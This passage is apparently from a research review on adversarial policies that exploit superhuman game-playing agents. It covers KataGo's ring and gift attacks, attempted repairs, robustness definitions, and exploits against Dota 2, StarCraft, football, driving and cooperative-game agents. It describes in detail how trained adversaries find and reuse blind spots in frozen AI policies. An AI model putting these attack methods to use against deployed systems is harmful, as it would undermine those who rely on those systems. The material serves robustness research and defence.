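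The attacker would almost certainly find something useful. If the simulator always gave the same reply in the same position, one win would be enough, because the attacker could repeat it move for move. If its play varied, the attacker could still learn which openings Carlsen knows least well and which endgames he tends to misplay. KataGo's exploitability alone therefore doesn't show that neural networks have a defect that people don't.

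But these weaknesses would differ in kind from KataGo's. Another participant argued that only a top grandmaster could exploit any pattern in Carlsen's play. A middling amateur can exploit KataGo's weakness, and beginners don't seem to share it. For Carlsen to fail in the same way, an opponent would have to find something like a strange arrangement of pawns that made him repeatedly ignore an obvious checkmate threat that a club player would stop. That seems unlikely because he has faced so many inventive opponents, but it is a guess, since nobody has played him a million times.

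Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closest to training an adversary against people. Doing this directly would take far too many trials, so they recorded how people behaved in a simple task and trained a small neural network to predict their choices. They then froze that network, trained an adversary against it, and tested the adversary on new people.

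| Task | Adversary's aim | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, some of which pay a reward | Make people prefer a chosen square | 157 | They chose it 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key for a common symbol but not for a rare one | Cause errors | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with the symbols in random order |
| Invest money with a partner who may return some of it | Earn as much as possible as the partner | 209 | It earned significantly more than random repayments did |

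In the task with two squares, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just reward people every time they chose the target. It placed the target's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to see them. In the investment game, it made generous repayments early to build trust, then cut them, and repaid nothing in the last round.

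The adversaries were also specific to their victims, as in Go. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the model of human players to choose the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained against that model.

These results support part of the objection, because an adversary that practiced on a frozen model of people could steer real people, who can adapt. But the effects were modest, and the errors weren't alien. Someone who keeps choosing a square because that choice has been rewarded is responding sensibly to misleading evidence. A less capable person wouldn't obviously do better, and nothing in the results resembles being 99% certain of winning just before a collapse. In the first task, the adversary also controlled the rewards, which is more power than an opponent in Go has.

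People also vary in how susceptible they are, which limits the damage, whereas every copy of a frozen program has the same weakness. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed the two-square and key-pressing tasks and classed 36% of people as resistant. A person's earlier behavior helped predict how susceptible they would be.

People also notice when they keep losing and change what they do, which makes them harder to exploit. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior*, human players had more trouble learning to beat a defense that adapted to them than one that randomized or stayed fixed. A trick that beat Carlsen once might beat him again, but he would study the game afterward. He could also explain the trick to other players in a few sentences, and they could avoid it without first losing to it. By contrast, Wu had to spend hours choosing example positions by hand to start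 teaching KataGo about rings.

People can still be manipulated. Swindlers use the same stories for years by finding new victims, and one success may be all they need. A program could also, in principle, adapt by learning while in use, but KataGo learns from its defeats only when its developers retrain it. Until then, anyone who knows the attack can use it again.

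## Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers and the team behind the original attack have tried three ways to remove the ring weakness: training on ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different kind of neural network. The repaired programs lost few or no games to the original adversary. Newly trained adversaries still beat every repaired program, although they generally took more compute to train, won less often, or worked only when the program searched little.

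### What would count as a repair

A program that stops losing to one adversary may still lose to another. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original attack, therefore define robustness in three ways that don't depend on any particular adversary.

A program is *human-robust* if opponents can't make it commit game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. Tseng and colleagues define this more precisely by imagining an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program isn't human-robust if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The observer chooses which decisions to hand over because the person would otherwise have to foresee the program's mistakes. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally"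 excludes beginners who save a ring by accident because they like to capture stones that are already dead.

*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation anyone would need to train a successful adversary. For a program with policy π, it can be written as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi_\alpha}\{\,C(\pi_\alpha) : \Pr(\pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1 - p\,\}$$

Here *C* is the computation used to train the adversary π_α, which may not use more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can check every possible adversary, so each successful attack only sets an upper limit on *R*. If an adversary that took 3,671 GPU-days to train wins 75% of its games, then *R* at *p* = 0.25 is at most 3,671 GPU-days. At *p* = 0.5, *R* is never more than the computation used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half its games. An attacker who can copy the program's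 weights gets that result without any training, so the measure is useful only when attackers can't copy them.

*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a Go program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program's results improve against a fixed version of itself. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, the program is bad at finding the kind of mistake the adversary exploits, even with more search.

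Replaying an old attack is a poor test of a repair by any of these definitions, because the old adversary was not trained against the repaired program. The better test is to freeze the repaired program and train a new adversary against it, as Gleave and colleagues did with their fine-tuned runners.

Tseng and colleagues thought Go should be one of the easier places to pass this test. Go programs are far stronger than people, an adversary can only choose among legal moves, and better defense doesn't have to weaken ordinary play. The ring attack was also a clear first target, because a novice can defend against it once someone explains it.

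### Training on ring positions

KataGo began training on ring positions in December 2022, using them in 0.08% of its self-play games. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players reported other kinds of rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against KataGo's network of May 2023, and it won 47% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained adversaries against two later networks, which had both trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. Against the December 2023 network, a new ring-building adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits.

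In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the newest attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The rings in this adversary's attack are longer and larger than those in the original attack.

Each network faced a different adversary, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat. The defense did help. The original adversary won 82% of its games against the undefended KataGo at a million visits, while the 2024 adversary won 56% against the defended version at 65,536 visits, about a fifteenth as much search. But the defended version is still badly broken, because it lost more than half its games with hundreds of times the search it needs to beat the best humans.

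The attacker's bill also went up, at least on paper. The 2024 adversary took 3,671 GPU-days in total, about 65% more than the original. KataGo's own training had grown in the meantime, so the attack's share of the victim's cost barely moved, from 10% to 9%. (Wang and colleagues had put the original attack at 14%, but Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of what KataGo cost to train.)

Training the May 2023 adversary took 3,378 of those 3,671 GPU-days, and adapting it to the 2024 network took the other 293. A year of additional defense therefore increased the total compute needed by less than a tenth for an attacker who kept the old adversary.

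### The gift attack

All these adversaries were developed from one that could already build rings. To encourage a different attack, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned an attack that uses no ring and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. Training this adversary took about 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

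In this attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of KataGo's stones at once. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the version of the superko rule in force forbids this because it would return the whole board to its arrangement before KataGo offered the two stones. One of the adversary's dead groups therefore comes back to life. A human player would avoid offering the two stones, for example by connecting them instead.

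This mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. It is also odd because the gift wouldn't gain KataGo anything even if the recapture were legal.

Wu examined the network's raw output in these positions. Its predictions didn't change when he changed the superko rule, so the network evidently doesn't account for the rule there. His best guess is that the network overgeneralizes. In more than 99.9% of positions, the choice of superko rule doesn't affect the right move. The shape used in the attack also comes up reasonably often in ordinary games, where the stones are usually played in a different order and the gift is harmless. The network has therefore trained on many harmless examples and very few exceptions.

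Wu's test is simple and fairly convincing about what the network ignores, though it doesn't establish why the network tends to play the gift. His account also explains why the attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so a search soon reaches the consequences. With a ring, the search may have to look much further ahead.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

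KataGo's developers trained against attacks that other people had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of attackers by automating both attack and defence. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the program until its results against the current adversary stopped improving. Then they froze the program and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most of its games at a chosen visit count or reached its training limit.

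During its turn to train, the program played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training, and the rest against itself. The program also played whole games against the adversary instead of starting from chosen positions. This takes more games but doesn't require a Go expert to choose the positions.

In each round, the program soon beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary was playing what Tseng and colleagues call a weak, degenerate strategy. When it used almost no search, the program stayed vulnerable throughout.

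The ninth adversary then beat the final program in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It still used rings, this time with a very small group inside. Training it and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days, more than three times as many as the original attack.

That adversary had followed the program through every round, which an outsider couldn't do, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new one with access only to the finished program. They started it from the same early version they had used for the gift attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% as much compute as the program's own training. At low visit counts, it learned to exploit the program sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit undefended KataGo. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4% of games, and more training wasn't helping. A second new adversary, which started from the finished original, won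 91% at 512 visits and also failed when the program searched more.

This is the most encouraging result of the three repairs. With plenty of search, the defended program would have beaten both of the adversaries that weren't used in its training. But a stalled training run is limited evidence of safety, because the original attack on KataGo also seemed to have stalled before it succeeded.

The repair also made the program worse at Go. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Training that spends nearly a fifth of its games on a bizarre opponent leaves fewer for learning to play well. The defended program is still far above human level, so some owners might accept the drop in strength.

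Finding attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computation, so that a program could train against many more of them.

### A different kind of network

The remaining repair used a vision transformer to test Wu's suggestion that convolution causes the trouble with rings. A vision transformer can directly relate any two parts of the board, however far apart. The other Go programs known to lose rings probably all used convolution too.

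Nobody had trained a strong Go program this way, so Tseng and colleagues built one. It learned entirely from its own games, since a network that learned from a convolutional program's games might have picked up the same errors. It trained for 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's training, and was weaker than a convolutional network with the same computation per move. With 32,768 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it "just shy of superhuman" at that setting.

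The original adversary had never played against the transformer or any program built like it, yet it won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games when the transformer had 65,536 visits. This training took about 409 GPU-days, less than it took to train the transformer. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board.

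Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never learn what is wrong with how it judges groups. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of other things the programs have in common, and a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues also mention work on a hybrid of the two kinds of network, which handled a set of ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but still got some wrong.

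The table collects the main results. Costs include any earlier adversary that the attack started from.

| Repaired program | Its visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
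| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring, trained in every round | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Ring, newly trained | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks odd because the transformer took so little compute to train and the adversary started with all the training of the original adversary.

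None of the programs is human-robust. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against these attacks virtually every time. Against the main ring attacks, a player only needs to capture the group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring, and that group has few liberties and no way to escape. Pelrine also reproduced several of the new attacks by hand. Extra search helped the repaired programs considerably against the gift attack and the newly trained ring attack, but the improvement was too slow against the strongest adversaries.

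### One weakness or many?

*Beyond the Board* calls the new attacks "qualitatively new". Wu objects that most of them are still ring attacks, and that which variety a given adversary finds isn't very meaningful. Rings differ in their size, whether they have an eye and how big it is, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties every nearby group has, and whether there is a ko to fight. Even if only ten such features mattered and each had only two forms, there would be 1,024 kinds of ring fight. An adversary needs only one that works, and gains little from finding others.

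The two sides agree that most of the reliable attacks belong to one overall class, but Tseng and colleagues count this against the defenses. People barely notice the differences between the variants, while the program has to learn each one more or less from scratch. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks have not learned the concept of a ring, which amateurs pick up easily.

Wu gives the better explanation of why the repairs failed. If what the network learns about one ring doesn't carry over to the next, nine rounds of training or a few hundred chosen positions cover very little of such a large space. The failure is still just as serious, because a beginner told to "capture the stones inside" doesn't need to see a thousand examples.

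The disagreement affects what to try next. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they hope that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. If Wu is right about the number of variants, that collection would have to be very large unless the network starts to generalize. The poor results of the newly trained adversaries at 4,096 visits may be an early sign of such generalization. The gift attack is a reason for caution, because a program that had mastered every possible ring would still have lost to it.

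Tseng and colleagues also propose replacing plain self-play with methods that aim for an equilibrium, or letting the program keep learning while people attack it, so that attackers can no longer practice against a fixed version.

### KataGo and its opponents in 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first official release to support them, and the new networks are "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". On August 25 the developers announced that self-play would soon switch to transformers too. By mid-September they thought that training problems were holding the transformers back and that fixing these problems would bring further gains.

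The log has no record of adversarial attacks on the new networks, and their greater strength doesn't show how well they would resist one. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which don't use the strategy of building a doomed ring. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the new design alone would solve the problem, but that program was small and briefly trained, so its results are weak evidence about these networks. Finding out would require training an adversary against one of the new networks.

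Shin Jin-seo's two wins over KataGo in July, just before that release, don't settle it either. PC Gamer headlined its report *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. That is right only if "series" means an official match, since Pelrine had already beaten a version of KataGo repeatedly without a handicap, whereas Shin had two extra stones. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, a report in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, more carefully calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, albeit with a handicap.

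Newspaper accounts of the three games describe cautious, high-quality Go, with no sign of a ring or of deliberately bad moves:

- In the first game, KataGo's second move upset everything Shin had prepared. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, traces the loss to a slight mistake at move 90, which forced Shin to try to kill a group in the center. The attempt failed.
- In the second, Shin chose an opening with a long, well-studied sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4.5 points.
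- In the third, Shin again avoided fighting and built solid territory, then attacked at move 80 and turned the attack into more territory. The margin was 11.5 points.

Shin began each game well ahead and tried to stay there by keeping play simple, whereas a ring attacker falls hopelessly behind by normal standards and needs a complicated fight. The match therefore tested KataGo's ordinary strength and provides almost no evidence about whether the ring weakness remains.

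A remark in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) may help explain why strong players don't stumble on the weakness more often. When a program starts a fight or leaves one of its groups undefended, human opponents assume that it has already worked out the answer, so they stay away. But when the group forms a ring, KataGo leaves it undefended because it has misjudged the danger, and an opponent who trusts the program will never discover the mistake.

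Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb". *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports Ke's explanation that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones and then found that people could do the same. In his account, the person plays messy, senseless-looking moves, and the program follows along and gradually collapses, even if it starts with a nine-stone advantage. Ke added that he could have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known this.

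This sounds like the ring attack, and Pelrine did win while giving a program nine stones. But messy play alone doesn't work, because the attack depends on knowing which bad moves lead to a ring. The claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since several similarly built programs misjudge rings, but Ke never had the chance to test it. The report doesn't name the program or version Ke had in mind or describe any particular game. His remarks are therefore better evidence that the attack has become common knowledge among top professionals than that it still works on the networks of 2026.

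## Evidence from other games, driving and teams of agents

The ring attack shows a weakness in one family of Go programs. Evidence about other agents comes from video games, chess, driving simulators and cooperative games. Four questions help to sort this evidence: whether the victim played at human level, whether the attacker used only legal actions, whether the attacker was otherwise weak, and whether the failure was alien, meaning that a much weaker human would have avoided it.

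### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five players, each controlling one character called a hero. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march toward the enemy base along three lanes, and towers defend each lane. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base.

OpenAI began with a one-on-one version of the game. In August 2017 its bot beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0, and Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable. OpenAI then set up the bot at a tournament, where players used over 1,000 games to try to beat it by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of successful exploit:

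- Players lured newly created creeps into chasing them, again and again, until dozens were following them around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- Players bought two particular items that made them faster than the bot at the start. This gave them a quick first kill, and they needed only one more to win.
- Players killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five difficult spells in a short time.

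The last of these took a lot of skill. The players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, when 58% of all players were below 3,000. OpenAI doesn't describe the other two as difficult. Creep pulling is probably the closest equivalent to the ring attack outside Go. It is legal, it looks like a strange way to play, and it beat a bot that the world's best player couldn't beat. A person would presumably notice a crowd of creeps running the wrong way and respond. But OpenAI doesn't give the players' success rate or the bot's estimate of its chances of winning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

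One professional, Pajkatt, had already beaten an earlier version by buying a healing item unusually early. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who had that item so soon. OpenAI added the item to the ones the bots could buy in training. OpenAI said that fixing the tournament exploits would have been similar, but it had already moved on to the full five-on-five game.

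OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, trained for ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a fairly simple form of self-play, in which the agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items.

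OpenAI then let the public play against the agent for four days. Before the event, OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to learn to what extent the agent was exploitable or could "otherwise be reliably beaten". According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the agent's learning was switched off, so the public faced a victim whose policy was fixed.

The agent won 7,215 of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4%. This slightly overstates its performance, because the humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. It won 99.0% of the 4,117 games that ended normally. The 42 human wins came from 29 teams, one of which won ten games in a row.

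The winning streak looks like an exploit. ONE Esports, a gaming news site, reports that the team used the same strategy throughout. Its players spread out, attacked buildings and avoided group fights with the agent's heroes. They protected their own buildings by killing the agent's creeps before they could reach the base, since buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near. After each attack, they escaped using invisibility, which the agent handled badly. Once the Ancient was exposed, the agent was slow to defend it, and players who had bought items for damaging buildings destroyed it quickly.

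But beating the agent took skill. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* puts the average rating of the 115 people who beat it at 6,500. OpenAI had said shortly before that a rating of about 5,000 was enough for the top 5%. The first team to win was a professional one from Thailand, after the agent had played hundreds of games. Players had pooled online what they knew about the agent's weaknesses, and Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

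So the ten-game streak probably depended heavily on a real blind spot, while most of the other wins could be ordinary good play. Reinforcement learning wasn't the only cause of the blind spot. OpenAI had written fixed rules for buying items and for controlling the courier that delivers them, and Brockman called these scripted parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change. He thought the agent could have learned to deal with invisibility.

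Four days is also a short time to look for exploits. The average team played 2.3 games, whereas the Go adversary played about a million. The event is good evidence that thousands of people couldn't quickly find an easy way to win, as players had against OpenAI's 2017 bot. It is much weaker evidence about what a trained adversary would have found. OpenAI retired the agent from competition that month.

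An agent can beat OpenAI Five in nearly every game without exploiting a blind spot. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch, using about 20% as much computation, and it beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. By the measure discussed earlier, OpenAI Five's exploitability is therefore at least 0.48 out of a possible 0.5. But the second agent was simply better at Dota. It needed less computation only because the developers had finished changing the game settings and the network, so it would have been wrong to infer a blind spot from the low training computation alone.

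OpenAI Five could also recognize at least some bad situations. In a 2018 exhibition, the audience deliberately gave an earlier version a poor set of heroes. The agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% and lost (OpenAI, 2018). KataGo, by contrast, estimated its chance of winning at 99% until its ring was about to be captured.

### AlphaStar and its exploiters

DeepMind expected plain self-play to work poorly in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies. Armies counter each other somewhat as rock, paper and scissors do, so an agent trained only by self-play could easily cycle through strategies without improving. The company's agent, AlphaStar, therefore learned from human games first and then trained in a league that included opponents designed to find its weaknesses.

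Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds of player in the league:

| Player | Number | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one for each of the game's races | Itself and all past players, with more games against those that beat it | Beat everybody |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The current main agents only | Find flaws in the main agents |
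| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Find flaws that the whole league shares |

The developers regularly reset the exploiters to the version that had only imitated humans, which kept them varied and meant that each new exploiter had to find a weakness quickly. Vinyals and colleagues say that exploiters may discover specialist strategies that other players could exploit in turn. A main exploiter is therefore close to an adversarial policy by design, except that its victim keeps learning and can fix the weakness.

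In a smaller experiment on one map, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The 284-point gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the version trained without exploiters. At least in this game, training against exploiters made the agent stronger in ordinary play, while the defended Go program became weaker.

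AlphaStar's final version ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. It played 30 games with each race on the public server, under an anonymous account, against whoever the server chose. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions don't measure how well the agent would perform if people could play it repeatedly. Nobody could study it between games, and most opponents presumably played it only once.

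The evidence that AlphaStar was robust comes from inside its league. As training went on, the main exploiters did worse, and the main agents did better against a separate set of agents trained to follow particular human strategies. Both results suggest that AlphaStar was getting harder to exploit, but they could also mean that exploiters with limited training time were failing to find the remaining weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* supports the second possibility. It reports that exploiters that are each given a specific goal are much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's were.

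People who knew the game well also thought AlphaStar still had weaknesses. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who plays as MaNa, says in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) that he could still spot some. Dave Churchill, a researcher who works on StarCraft programs, told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. Neither described a method that a weak player could use to win repeatedly, so whether one exists is an open question.

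### Looking for bad positions directly

A tester can search for situations that an agent handles badly without using an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses a method called MADRID to do this for TiZero, a leading agent in a football video game.

MADRID divides the field into 160 cells and stores, for each cell, the worst situation found so far with the ball in that cell. It takes a stored situation, changes it slightly, and compares TiZero's result from there with that of a reference policy. The difference is TiZero's regret. If the reference policy scores from some position 60% of the time and TiZero 10% of the time, the regret is 50 percentage points. If the new situation has a higher regret than the stored one, it replaces it. MADRID repeats the search for several reference policies.

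Using regret is sensible because some positions are hopeless for any policy, so failing in them doesn't reveal a weakness. The search found many different situations in which TiZero did worse than a reference policy, including one involving the offside rule.

These are real faults, but MADRID can place the players and the ball anywhere. An opponent would have to reach the same situation through play, a difficulty that also limited the attack with extra stones in Go. TiZero's standing is based on comparisons with other programs, so it isn't clear how it compares with a skilled human player.

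Chess engines can be tested for errors without a reference policy. If neither side can castle any more, flipping a chess position from left to right doesn't change who is winning, so an engine that evaluates the two boards differently must be wrong about at least one of them. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used this kind of check and found that Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human, sometimes gave opposing evaluations to equivalent boards.

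A consistency check can prove that a superhuman program has made an error, which is useful when no human is good enough to judge. It doesn't establish that an opponent could reach the position, or that a weaker player would evaluate it correctly. It can also miss serious faults, since a Go network that misjudged rings the same way in every orientation would pass a mirror test.

### Driving

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained cars to make a learned driver fail in Highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The simulator leaves out perception, so the learned driver receives the positions of other cars directly and only has to decide how to drive.

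The attackers are "neutral" in that they have no part in the victim's task and aren't its declared opponents. They also don't know the victim's reward. Their own reward comes from damage to the victim and delay. Because each attacker sees only what is near it, a separate network with memory estimates the reward at each step from these partial views. It learns to make its estimates over an episode add up to the final outcome, which the attackers know.

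| Simulated scenario | Victim's success rate without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, three victims and three attackers | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim and three attackers | 72% | 28% |

The drop is large, but its cause is uncertain. The attackers are rewarded for delaying the victim, so they may succeed by blocking the road, which would stop even a perfect driver. Evidence of an alien failure would be, for example, a victim that crashes because of a car that poses no danger to it. The victims were also probably not at human level, since they failed at 28% of intersections when nobody was attacking them.

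The adversary's actions were legal only in the sense that an ordinary car could take them in the simulator. Causing a crash on purpose would break the law on a real road. The law might deter some attackers, but it wouldn't protect a driving agent that fails.

The same method worked in small StarCraft II battles, where neutral soldiers interfered with a fight between two other sides. In an eight-against-eight battle, the victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8%. Retraining the victims in one of the harder scenarios raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered it from 95% to 35% when there was no attack. Relative to the gain, this loss was much larger than the defended Go program's.

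### Partners who do not want to fail

Both players in a cooperative game share a reward, which makes sabotage an easy attack. It also means that self-play doesn't prepare an agent for difficult partners, because both copies of the agent gain by avoiding its weaknesses rather than by finding them, as an opposing copy would in a competitive game.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes what happens when researchers ignore the problem. In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together, agents trained to be bad partners stood in front of the plates so that nobody could finish a dish. The best-response condition described earlier prevents this:

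$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \ \text{for some } \pi'$$

Here *U* is the shared reward, π_ν the victim, π_α the adversary, and BR(π′) the set of best responses to a possible partner π′. A small game shows the effect. The victim picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
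|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always picks E, which the victim cannot counter. But the condition rules out E because it is never a best response: C or D always scores higher. Against a victim that always plays A, the adversary now picks D, which would be the right choice with a partner who plays B. The victim can now learn to defend itself. If it mixes A and B equally, it averages 0.5 against any adversary that meets the condition.

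In a zero-sum game, the condition changes nothing. The adversary that hurts the victim most is already a best response to the victim itself.

Checking the condition directly is impractical with neural networks, so the method adds a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to score well with its manipulator, which keeps it rational. The manipulator is trained to make the adversary do badly with the victim, by predicting how its own behavior will change what the adversary learns next. The adversary also plays some practice games with the victim, so that it doesn't fail merely because the victim is unfamiliar. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

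An Overcooked agent scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself in a cramped kitchen, but 4.6 when paired with the rational adversary. The agent had learned to expect the two cooks to move clockwise around each other. The adversary went counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

This striking failure has a very small cause. Two people who met in a narrow kitchen would sort it out in a few seconds, so the failure looks strange by human standards. But the adversary yields no more than the victim does, and the pair fail together. The adversary isn't a weak player, since the method requires it to perform excellently with some partner. The agent's score of 240 with a copy of itself is also little evidence of how it compares with a human cook, who would have to work with strangers.

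The same researchers avoided this failure by using their method to train varied partners alongside each other. In that kitchen, those agents scored 240 both with each other and with copies of themselves.

An agent that does well against a rational adversary may still be an inflexible partner. In another game, two agents earn rewards by collecting coins of the same color without seeing each other. An agent trained by self-play averaged 0.98 in training and 0.96 against the adversary described above. A second attack searched for partners with whom this agent would do badly but some other agent would do well. Under that attack, the agent's score fell to 0.16.

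### Attackers with a limited view

The Go adversary sees the whole board, but an attacker facing a group of drones would often see only some of them. Obstacles, distance, restricted areas and faulty sensors can all hide an opponent. Ma and colleagues' SUB-PLAY attack therefore trains a separate policy for each number of victims that might be visible. Against two victims, it trains three policies, for seeing neither, one or both. During the attack, it switches between these policies as victims come into view or disappear.

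Some of these situations are rare, so their policies would have little experience to learn from. SUB-PLAY therefore also trains each policy on experience from similar situations. Ma and colleagues report that it beat Gleave and colleagues' earlier attack in two simulated games in which small teams chase or evade each other. Retraining the victims on the attack wasn't enough to stop it. Switching among several victim policies helped moderately, as did fine-tuning.

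Neither game has a human standard of play, so the result is mainly about attackers. Hiding part of the scene doesn't by itself protect a victim. Ma and colleagues give another reason to assume that the victim's policy stays fixed. Drones and legged robots that experiment while in use can crash, so their makers may leave the policies unchanged for months or years.

Some earlier attacks may also have failed because the adversary's rewards were poor. In the robot sumo contests, the adversary was rewarded only for winning and found little to exploit. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) have a language model write more detailed rewards, for example for unbalancing the opponent. A second language model compares how well adversaries learn from each version, and the first uses the comparison to write better ones. The method also replaces the victim's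 actions with random ones to find the moments when a mistake would hurt the victim most. The attacker needs a simulator that allows this, but the finished adversary only plays against the victim. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier attacks achieved, so failed attacks from a few years ago are weak evidence that a victim was safe.

### Taking away the victim's moves

Some attacks that look similar fall outside the definition. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studies an attacker that removes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. For instance, a poker player might be unable to raise with a strong hand. The victims are small agents playing simplified poker and simple grid games.

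In the largest poker game, the victim normally lost 0.09 per hand. Removing actions at random increased the loss to 0.63, and a trained attacker increased it to 3.00. Part of that gap could be because the trained attacker removed actions in more situations, so Kujur also compared the two in a smaller game with the number of situations held equal. The trained attacker still did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal.

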